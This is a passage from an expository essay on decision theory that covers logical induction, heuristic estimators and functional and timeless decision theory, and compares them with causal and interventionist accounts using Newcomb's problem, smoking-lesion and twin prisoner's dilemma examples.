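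Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and takes longer to run as its input grows. For each n, the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is a theorem, since running the program proves it. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run would take a billion days. The same result covers two programs that always agree. The claim that they agree on a given input is always a theorem and quick to write down, so the inductor eventually assigns a high probability to agreement on inputs that nobody has had time to run. This is the kind of correlation that Yudkowsky described between the calculators, and the inductor arrives at it without anyone adding a node to a causal graph.

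### Far-off digits of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with no pattern to find, using the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody can calculate the digits in time. The nth claim, which is already true or false, is that the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7. Suppose, as seems likely, that 7s make up a tenth of these digits and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common. Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling a share each time, because the shares would pay out only 10 cents on average.

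This justifies the betting woman's 10% better than her having no reason to favour any digit. Similar claims turn out true 10% of the time, and that figure holds until the deductive process determines the digit and the price moves to zero or $1.

When computations are correlated, correct probabilities can look inaccurate. Suppose the first sentence in a list is true if a certain far-off digit is even, the next ten are true if a second digit is even, the next hundred if a third is, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But if a billion sentences share a digit that proves to be even, all of them are true, and her record looks terrible even though each probability was right. The same problem arises when probabilities are judged by their success rate across many copies of one computation. The theorems therefore guarantee that probabilities will match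 long-run frequencies only under certain conditions, for example that the frequency of true sentences converges, or that the reasoner learns how earlier cases turned out before she assigns a probability to the next.

### Limits of the guarantees

All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs a probability for one output before she chooses, but logical induction doesn't guarantee a good one by then. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

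In 1964 Gaifman asked that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim, and no counterexample, approach certainty that the claim always holds. No computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit. This impossibility matters less for computation nodes, because running a computation that finishes would in principle give its output.

A logical inductor has no causal structure, which is the omission most relevant to Pearl's graphs. Its prices amount to a probability distribution, which can fit arrows in either direction, as with fire and smoke. Two separate questions are whether the order in which an inductor learns things could help orient the arrows, and what its prices imply about an output that the computation doesn't have.

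### Estimating from the structure of the problem

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity from the way it is built up. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to turn this practice into a theory. They start from the idea, which they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao among others, that two events should count as independent until somebody finds a connection between them.

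They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But if x is odd, x + 2 is odd too and so more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and the other known connections raises the estimate by about 30%.

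The method also gives probabilities for facts about a fixed computation. One such fact is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits, produces all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs. If each has an independent 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

Christiano and colleagues use the term "heuristic estimator" for an efficient program that would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess at the expression's value. Let X be 1 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186 and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the calculator on Neptune. With no argument connecting the machines, the estimator multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and puts the chance that both show 669186 at 25%, the same mistake as in the physical graph. Given a proof that X = Y, it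 must treat XY as equal to X, because each is 0 or 1, and the estimate rises to the correct 50%. The proof plays the same role as the added node in Yudkowsky's graph, and someone still has to supply it.

Such a program is surprisingly hard to build. Suppose it estimates each quantity as the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing more has been proved about them, it gives ½ to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1, since exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimates add up correctly, respect proofs, and don't change when somebody repeats an argument. They knew of no estimator with all six.

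A high probability from such an estimator also would not mean that the question is nearly settled. For example, if we carelessly apply the presumption of independence to x and x + 1, it implies with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers are both prime. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate measures what could happen by chance if the known connections were the only ones. It leaves out the possibility that somebody will notice another, and it can get worse even when the argument added to it is valid.

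Later work has refined the requirements. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explores them for circuits of simple logic gates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since its estimate should already correct for any error it can predict.

### When the answer becomes known

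These probabilities last only as long as the ignorance they reflect. Suppose the woman knows that both calculators work and gradually becomes more certain that 678 × 987 is 669186.

| Her probability for 669186 | Probability that both displays show it | Figure if the displays were independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99% | 98.01% | 0.99 points |
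| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The correlation shrinks as her doubt decreases and disappears when she is certain, as it would for any fact. If A has probability 1, then P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) P(B), so A is independent of every B. The same holds if A has probability 0.

The change is easier to see with machines that sometimes fail. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers. Before she has done the sum, reading 669168 in Mongolia makes her 98% confident that she would read it on Neptune too. Once she has done the sum and knows that 669168 is wrong, she concludes from the same reading that the machine in Mongolia is broken, and her probability for 669168 on Neptune stays at 1%.

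In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated reasoning about logical facts with the expression P(RIEMANN | true(¬TPC)). This is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Both conjectures were open at the time.

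On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found it while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The twin prime conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the statistician Su Weijie told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a solution was far off. Su had just used AI to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart.

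For anyone who accepts the proof, the Riemann hypothesis now has probability 1, even conditional on the twin prime conjecture being false. The 2017 expression, read as an ordinary conditional probability, therefore no longer contains any information about how the two conjectures are related. The proof may contain some, but mathematicians do not yet clearly understand its ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the expected path to human understanding as "arduous".

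An agent who works out what she will choose before choosing is in a similar position. She assigns probability 1 to the output of her decision computation, so its correlation with her twin's choice vanishes, and she can't condition on the option she is certain she will reject. But the structural equations don't change. The equation for a working calculator still specifies what it displays for each value of O_P, including 669168.

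## Choosing the output of one's own decision computation

If an agent's choice is the output of a computation, she can ask what would follow from each output it might have, and pick the one with the best consequences. Anyone could use the calculators' equations to ask a similar question, such as what the displays would show if 678 × 987 were 669168, but the answer has no practical use because nobody gets to choose the product.

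Yudkowsky introduced choosing the output of one's own decision computation as a second addition to Pearl's graphs, after computation nodes. His example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings at 7 a.m., run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and put the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who has inspected every detail of Andy at 7 a.m., but hasn't worked out what he will do, is in the same position as the woman with the two calculators. The observer's graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to the original's.

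Andy can use the same graph for his own choice. Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal decision theorist. Bob has watched a thousand games, and whenever a player takes only box B, he correctly infers that the box is full. When his own turn comes, he cuts every arrow into his act and treats the act as unrelated to the prediction. He therefore has one graph for other people's choices and another for his own, and only the first has a record of success. Bob can answer that he needs the first graph to predict and the second to find out what an act would bring about. Yudkowsky grants that someone could accept the graph with the computation node as a description of the situation and still choose in some other way.

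TDT and FDT move the surgery to the computation node. Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- P is the agent's probability distribution. Its variables include the outputs of computations as well as physical events.
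- G is a graph of those variables. Its arrows stand for logical and mathematical dependence as well as physical causation.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the acts open to her.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value according to P.
- do is Pearl's surgery, here on the node for the output of the agent's own decision function.
- argmaxₐ picks the act a that makes the expected value highest.

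An FDT agent sets the node for her decision computation's output to each act in turn, recomputes everything downstream, and performs the act with the highest expected utility. CDT's rule is argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is what the agent's body does and OBS is what she observes. A CDT agent conditions on the observation x, while an FDT agent uses x to specify which node to set. This difference matters only when what the agent sees depends on what she decides.

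Yudkowsky and Soares call the imagined scenario for each act a "hypothetical" and compare it to notes on scratch paper. The agent uses the hypothetical to rank acts and doesn't have to believe any of it. The rule takes the graph G as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for finding the non-causal arrows in G "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

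### A model that contains its own output

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the rule. On the left it is the act the agent performs, while on the right it names a variable in her model. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs on the right to mark the difference. For example, if x is 3, then Z followed by an underlined x is the variable called Z3.

The name of this variable includes P and G, so the model has to contain a description of itself. Pasting in the full text would never end, because the pasted copy would need a copy of its own. Programmers get round this with a trick called quining, which also works in English:

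Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, although it contains only half of its own text and a recipe for producing the rest. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) generalizes this. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. So a programmer can write a decision program whose model has a variable accurately labelled "the output of this program on these inputs".

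The agent can include this variable in her graph without knowing its value, just as the woman with the calculators could label a node "678 × 987" without doing the multiplication. She doesn't need to predict her own choice, because surgery overwrites whatever probabilities she gave it. This avoids a second regress, in which an agent who tried to find her output by simulating her whole calculation would have to simulate the simulation as well. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) suggests that this may be why decisions require surgery.

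### Newcomb's problem, three times

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with three agents. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT, and Fiona follows FDT. The predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes.

Eve conditions on her act. If she takes one box, it is full with probability 99%, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (The paper prints $999,000 for Eve's first figure, which is a slip.)

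Carl performs surgery on his act. The prediction isn't downstream of the act, so box B has the same probability p of being full whether he takes one box or both. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 to him. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more whatever p is, so he takes both.

Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function, which has arrows to her act and the prediction. If she sets the output to "one box", she takes one box, and box B is full with probability 99%. If she sets it to "both boxes", she takes both, and the probability that box B is full drops to 1%.

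| Agent | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| Carl (CDT) | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| Fiona (FDT) | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

Fiona's figures match Eve's, but Eve would use a 99% correlation whatever its source. Fiona uses it because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction. Without that arrow, she would treat the prediction as unaffected by her decision, as Carl does.

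Fiona can follow this argument herself, so she is almost certain that she will take one box, and 99% sure that it is full. She still leaves the other $1,000 because she reasons that she could only take both boxes if her decision function output "both boxes", in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen it. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time.

Carl will object that two boxes always hold $1,000 more than one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that he is changing the act while keeping the prediction fixed, like someone who imagines a working calculator getting a sum wrong. They add that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of the principle that one should never choose an act that does worse in every case, so the principle can't settle which hypotheticals to use. This is a fair reply to Carl, but for the same reason Fiona's hypotheticals can't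 show that he is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on the argument that one-boxers end up richer, which causal theorists reject.

Carl's figures have a weakness even if we don't accept Fiona's. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who has never been wrong and who filled box B for 63 of the last 100 players. A causal agent who hasn't yet worked out his choice might set p at 63%. Suppose there is also a third button that takes both boxes and bets $100 that box B is full, returning $500 if it is. At 63%, the bet looks worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. The predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so the bet loses. He can protect himself by first predicting that he will take both boxes and lowering p to match, but then he needs to know his decision before he can safely make it. Fiona doesn't, because she uses a different probability that the box is full in each of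 her hypotheticals.

### Exact and approximate twins

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the output of the shared decision function has an arrow to each twin's choice. If the function outputs "cooperate", both twins cooperate and Fiona gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. Carl holds fixed the probability that his twin cooperates, so he defects.

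Few pairs of people are exact twins. For an agent who is unsure whether another is running the same computation, Yudkowsky adds a gating variable, as he does for a calculator that may have a different sum to do. Suppose that the other player runs Fiona's computation with probability r, and otherwise runs an unrelated one that cooperates with probability c. Then

- cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × c × $1,000,000
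- defecting is worth $1,000 + (1 − r) × c × $1,000,000

The terms with c are the same in both lines, so cooperation is better whenever r × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means the chance that the other player runs the same computation must be more than one in a thousand. The unrelated computation's output makes no difference to the choice, since Fiona's decision doesn't affect it.

The threshold is low because the other player's cooperation is worth a thousand times as much as one's own defection. If it were worth only twice as much, r would have to be above 50%. The result also assumes that there is a sensible way to say that two different minds are running the same computation.

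### The lesion and the gum

FDT can recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without also recommending that an agent give up smoking when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent's act correlates with the prediction in one case and with cancer in the other, but the correlations have different sources. In Newcomb's problem, the correlation runs through the agent's decision function, since the predictor in effect works out what that function will do. In the smoking case, the lesion produces the correlation without computing the function.

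Yudkowsky makes the same point with chewing gum instead of smoking, because smoking really does cause cancer and this can distort people's intuitions. In his story, a gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

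Gum helps everyone, but most of the people who chew it have the gene, so chewing is bad news. As a possible explanation for this pattern, Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene run a computation E, which follows a simple form of EDT and returns "don't chew", while people with the gene run a computation X, which returns "chew". The gene has an arrow to each person's susceptibility and another to their choice, where it determines which of E and X produces the choice. It has no arrow to the output of either computation, because a gene can affect which computation someone runs but not what that computation returns.

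Say that half the population has the gene, and that a man who runs X if he has it doesn't know whether he does. His chances of dying depend on how he works them out:

| Method | If gum | If no gum |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | 89% | 11% |
| Surgery on the act (CDT) | 48.5% | 55% |
| Surgery on the output of X (TDT) | 50% | 55% |

In the last row, his chance of having the gene is 50% in both columns, because changing the output of X changes what carriers do but not who is a carrier. If X avoided gum, everyone would avoid it, and avoiding it would no longer be a sign of good health. The row also differs slightly from CDT's, because people who lack the gene run E and avoid gum whatever X returns.

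Fiona's treatment of the smoking lesion has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion makes an agent value smoking at $1,000, while an agent without it values smoking at −$1. These different preferences give two different decision functions, and the lesion determines which one controls the act. Fiona cannot tell which she is running. If p is her probability of having the lesion, setting the lesion-bearer's function to "smoke" leaves p unchanged and raises her expected utility by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

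Both papers admit that the example is strange. In a population of causal decision theorists, everyone would chew gum once the research came out, so chewing gum would no longer be evidence of anything. In a population that followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that frightens Eve would not exist. For her fear to be justified, she must live among people who decide differently from her, and know neither this nor her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the example is unfair to EDT and recommend that philosophers stop using it.

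*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an article on the website Arbital, also objects to the expected utilities that CDT calculates. In its example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent is deciding whether to stroke a healthy cat. She has a 10% chance of carrying the parasite, but the chance rises to 20% for anyone seen stroking a cat. Being free of the parasite is worth $100, and stroking the cat is worth $1. CDT correctly recommends stroking the cat but values this at $91, although people who stroke cats get $81 on average. The article counts this against CDT because it holds that an agent's picture of the act she actually performs should match reality.

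By that standard, Fiona's calculation for the smoking lesion fails too. Suppose p is one half and agents without the lesion never smoke. Fiona values smoking at $500,500 and refraining at $500,000. But anyone in this population who smokes must have the lesion, and can expect only $11,000. Fiona's figure for smoking is an average over two agents she might be, only one of whom will ever smoke. Her calculation ranks the acts correctly but doesn't predict what an agent who smokes will receive.

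### Three copies and a button

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* gives a case with no predictor and no lesion. Somebody runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent, and each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and each press costs her $1.

A CDT agent performs surgery on one copy's act and leaves the other two as they are.

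| Other copies that press | This copy presses | This copy does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1 | $0 |
| One | $998 | −$1 |
| Both | $997 | $998 |

Pressing pays only in the middle row, where the agent's own press wins the prize. She knows that the other two copies are identical and will act alike, so she gives that row a probability of zero. In the other rows, pressing costs $1 and gains nothing, so she and her copies do nothing, and she gets $0.

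Two of the four figures she relies on describe impossible situations. The −$1 in the top row requires one copy to press while two identical copies don't, and the $998 in the bottom row requires two copies to press while an identical third doesn't. Only $0 and $997 are possible. An FDT agent intervenes on a node with arrows to all three acts, so she compares these two figures and presses.

In a variant of the case, presses are free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses. Identical deterministic copies will never pay this penalty. But if a CDT agent expects the others to do nothing, the penalty still deters her from pressing, so all three copies can end up with $0 when $1,000 is available at no risk. The post acknowledges that an FDT agent also imagines impossible things, since her function has only one output, but describes the impossibility of one copy pressing alone as much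 harder to accept.

The result depends heavily on how certain the agent is. In the original version, a CDT agent will press if she thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that exactly one of the other copies will press, because her expected gain from the $1,000 prize then exceeds the $1 cost. Readers of the post also asked about copies that can randomise. In one reader's example, the prize is $5, and the best plan for all three copies is to press with a probability of about 89%. If the other two follow this plan, a CDT agent gains exactly as much by pressing as by not pressing, so she has no reason to depart from it. But she also has no reason to depart from a plan of never pressing, since she would lose money by pressing alone. A causal theorist can therefore say that CDT permits the good outcome when agents can randomise, though it doesn't select it. This defence doesn't work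 for deterministic copies that know they are identical.

### How much the surgery does

FDT makes two changes to EDT. It replaces the act with a computation node, and it intervenes on that node instead of conditioning on it. In every problem so far, the first change alone is enough to produce FDT's recommendation.

The reason is in Pearl's formula for surgery. Let D be the decision node and suppose that it has no parents, so its factor in the joint distribution is simply P(D = a). Surgery deletes this factor. Conditioning divides the whole product by P(D = a), which cancels the same factor and leaves the same remainder. For a node with parents, the two results are related by

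P(v | D = a) = P(v | do(D = a)) × P(a | pa) / P(a)

where v is any combination of values for the other variables and pa is the part of it that concerns D's parents. The fraction at the end makes parent values more probable if they favour a, and less probable if they don't. When there are no parents, it equals 1.

Yudkowsky recounts that Pearl used this fact to describe interventions without any special operation. The modeller gives the sprinkler an extra parent F, which is either "idle" or an instruction such as "set to on". When F is idle, the season controls the sprinkler as usual. Otherwise, F controls it. If F has no parents, conditioning on "set to on" gives exactly the same result as surgery on the sprinkler. An agent's decision computation plays much the same role in her graph as F, but it can have arrows to other people's acts as well as her own.

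Fiona's decision function has no parents in her graph for Newcomb's problem, so an evidential agent who conditioned on the function's output would calculate the same expected payoffs as Fiona, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. This agent would also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion has an arrow to the act but none to the function, so learning what the function returns doesn't change the probability of having the lesion. Eve refrains because she conditions on the act, which is downstream of the lesion.

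The same is true of a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. An agent, Eve, can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check. If Eve is nearly sure that she will take the $1, she reasons that taking $100 would mean that a ray had hit her, so she takes the $1. Conditioning on the decision instead of the act avoids this problem, because the ray interferes between the two. If her function outputs "$100", a ray is still very unlikely, so she expects almost $100.

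In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a rule, argmaxₐ E(V | FDT = a), as "an evidential version of FDT" that some of the theory's supporters hope for. They set it aside because they have no definition of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences, and all but one of the sentences "the function outputs a" are false. This is an obstacle for an agent who has already worked out her choice, and surgery avoids it. But as long as she is unsure of her output, she can compute the conditional probability as the usual ratio. If the node has no parents, the answer will be the same as FDT's. Yudkowsky's 2010 description of TDT uses the language of conditioning, with the agent evaluating expected utility "conditional upon the output of an abstract decision computation".

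So the surgery matters for ranking uncertain outputs only if the decision node has parents. Physical facts are poor candidates for parents because the inputs P, G and x are part of the node's name. A lesion or a gene can change which function someone runs, but not what a given function returns. The remaining candidates are other mathematical facts, such as the intermediate results from which the output follows.

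Yudkowsky's 2009 post discusses an example from Gary Drescher, who had proposed a rival theory. An agent has seven possible acts, A1 to A7, each worth the number in its name. After working out that A7 is worth 7, she considers A6 and reasons, "I always choose the best act, so if I choose A6, it must be worth at least 7." If she is certain of everything, this contradicts her knowledge that A6 is worth 6. If she is slightly unsure of her calculations, conditioning on the output "A6" will make her think she has undervalued A6. Surgery prevents both errors by cutting the output off from the calculations that lead to it, so A6 is still worth 6 when she imagines choosing it.

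*Operationalizing FDT* treats cutting these arrows as optional, and its author is undecided about it. The choice matters in the post's version of a puzzle about blackmail. Early in life, someone finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Her death doesn't depend on whether she burns the money. If she conditions on her decision, she burns the $10, because doing so implies that she won't die soon. If she first cuts the arrows into her decision, she keeps the money, because burning it wouldn't affect her survival. The author doubts that anyone could be in this position, because it is hard to see how she could prove such a thing unless burning the money influenced when she dies.

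## Intervening on a disposition or decision rule instead

An agent's act has physical causes, such as her character and the state of her brain. Several authors have proposed that she intervene on one of these causes, so that all the arrows in her graph can remain ordinary causal arrows.

CDT's surgery treats an act as if nothing caused it. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, calls this the principle that "acts are exogenous". He derives it from the principle that an agent's decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between, because those probabilities play no part in forming her intention. A variable with parents needs a probability for each of its values given its parents' values, so an act without probabilities can't have parents.

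An agent can predict other people's acts from their beliefs, desires and habits. Spohn sees no reason why the agent couldn't predict her own acts in the same way, since she knows far more about herself. The predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on such causes. Still, ignoring them, as surgery on the act does, often gives good advice. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, defends this surgery because people who simply conditioned on their acts would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely.

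### A cause that is usually idle

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) treats an intervention on a variable as an extra cause of it, a parent F that is either "idle" or an instruction to set the variable. Conditioning on the instruction gives the same result as surgery on the graph, however likely the instruction was beforehand. Observing and intervening are then both ordinary conditioning, the first on the variable's value and the second on F. In the lawn example with a dry and a rainy season, the chance of rain is 20% if the sprinkler is running and F is idle, and 35% if F is "set to on". If a neighbour sees the sprinkler running without knowing why, and had thought there was a 10% chance that somebody would switch it on by hand, he should now put the chance of rain at about 23%.

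F can also stand for a change to the function that controls X. For example, rewiring the sprinkler to run only in the rainy season changes how it responds to the season without fixing it on or off.

### Whether a decision is an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour reinterpreted the dispute between EDT and CDT using the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an intervention. They proposed that both sides could accept EDT's formula and disagree only about what to condition on. If an agent sees her decision as an ordinary event, with causes in her character, she conditions on the act and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If she sees it as an intervention, she conditions on F = do(act) and takes both boxes, because the prediction isn't downstream of F. According to Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019), Meek and Glymour take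 no stand on which view of herself an agent should have.

The story of Newcomb's problem favours the first view. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that an agent who sees herself as intervening must think the predictor can't foresee her choice. But the predictor foresees nearly everyone's choice, and the agent has no reason to think she is an exception.

Even a slight doubt about whether she is intervening would change her choice. Let q be her probability that she is not intervening, and suppose it is the same whichever option she takes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box instead of two raises the chance that box B is full by 0.98 × q. That is worth $980,000 × q, while leaving box A behind costs $1,000. She should therefore take one box if q is more than about one in a thousand.

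According to Stern, a two-boxer can reply that only interventions are genuine choices and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. She then ignores the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is. This reply is consistent, but a two-boxer who accepts it chooses for a situation that she is almost certain she is not in.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that the required interventions may not exist. Perhaps the agent's character fully determines her act, and the predictor makes mistakes only because of imperfect information about that character. Then no independent cause of the act could serve as F. Robots are probably in this position too, and they still have decisions to make. Even if there is an independent cause, it may be one the agent can't control. For example, random electrical activity in a muscle could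 make her reach for one box regardless of her character, and this would count as an intervention in the technical sense.

Conditioning on an intervention can also give different advice from CDT. Schwarz develops an example of Stern's, which we can apply to an agent who is sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer. She is evenly split between two hypotheses. The first gives her a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer, and the second gives her a 10% chance of each. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, and she puts her overall chance of cancer at 50%. But intervening to smoke would be evidence for the first hypothesis, raising its probability to 90%. Her chance of cancer given that she intervenes to smoke is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so she may refrain from smoking for no good reason.

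Stern's remedy requires each option to have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. If both hypotheses gave an agent a 50% chance of intervening to smoke, doing so would not be evidence for either, and her probability of cancer would stay at 50%. Schwarz prefers to calculate each act's expected utility separately under each hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the agent's current probabilities for the hypotheses. This is close to Lewis's and Skyrms's versions of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that box B is full and that it is empty. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 under each, so the method recommends it without referring to interventions.

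### Surgery on the innards

The agent could instead perform the surgery on whatever produces the act. Salamon's *Decision theory* compares surgery on the act, on the agent's "innards" (the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions) and on the output of her algorithm.

| Surgery on | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin who can't scan her |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Both boxes | Defect |
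| The innards | One box | Defect |
| The algorithm's output | One box | Cooperate |

An agent who intervenes on her innards takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor scanned her brain and so her innards physically caused the prediction. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she defects, because the intervention makes her innards independent of everything except their physical effects, and her twin's choice isn't one of these. She would cooperate if having cooperative innards physically caused her twin to cooperate, for instance because the twin could scan her before choosing.

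One reader asked what a graph with both the innards and the algorithm would look like. Another suggested drawing an arrow from the algorithm to the innards and one from the innards to the act. Surgery on the innards would then cut the arrow from the algorithm, and that arrow is the agent's only connection with her twin.

Even in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when the agent intervenes. If the predictor scanned her brain yesterday, intervening on the state of her brain today, while she is deliberating, does not change the prediction, so she takes both boxes. To get the million by this method, she has to intervene on a state she was in before she heard about the boxes.

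### Spohn's early decision

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but in 2012 he argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. He distinguishes an act from the decision behind it, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. A "reflexive" decision graph includes the decision as a variable, which an ordinary one leaves out.

His reflexive graph for Newcomb's problem has four variables: the decision B\*, the act B, the prediction P and the money M. Arrows run from the decision to both the prediction and the act, and from each of those to the money. Every arrow represents ordinary causation forward in time. Since deciding to take one box makes the predictor likely to fill box B, a causal theorist who evaluates decisions with this graph will decide to take one box.

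Spohn finds the argument more convincing in Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if by midnight he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check his intention, and he gets the money if it detects the intention, whether or not he drinks. At noon he will have no reason to drink, and if he foresees this, he seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that truly deciding includes refusing to reconsider. A decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours' illness, so the man should decide to drink and then do it.

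Eells had drawn a different graph of Newcomb's problem in 1982, in which an unspecified common cause X has arrows to the prediction and the decision, and the decision has an arrow to the act. Once the agent knows what she has decided, her act gives her no further information about X or the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, as in Eells's graph, someone who has the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer other than through smoking, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

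Knowing the decision B\* would make the act B uninformative about the prediction P in Spohn's graph too, since B\* is the only link between them. Spohn avoids Eells's conclusion by leaving this knowledge out of the model the agent uses to choose. Removing B\* gives a smaller graph with an arrow from B to P. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" because it represents the removed common cause, not an influence on the past.

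Under Spohn's general rule for removing a common cause, the shadow arrow should run forward in time, from the prediction to the act. Surgery on the act would then delete the arrow, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn reverses the arrow in this case, arguing that a decision's side effects should count in the same way whether they come before or after the act. This is reasonable if the agent is choosing B\*, but a two-boxer who thinks she is choosing only B has no reason to accept the reversal.

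The agent must also have made her decision before the prediction. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account, because in the usual story she starts deliberating only when she is standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. But discovering a commitment is different from making one, so someone who finds that she has always been committed to two boxes can no longer affect the prediction by physical means.

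### A variable for each mechanism

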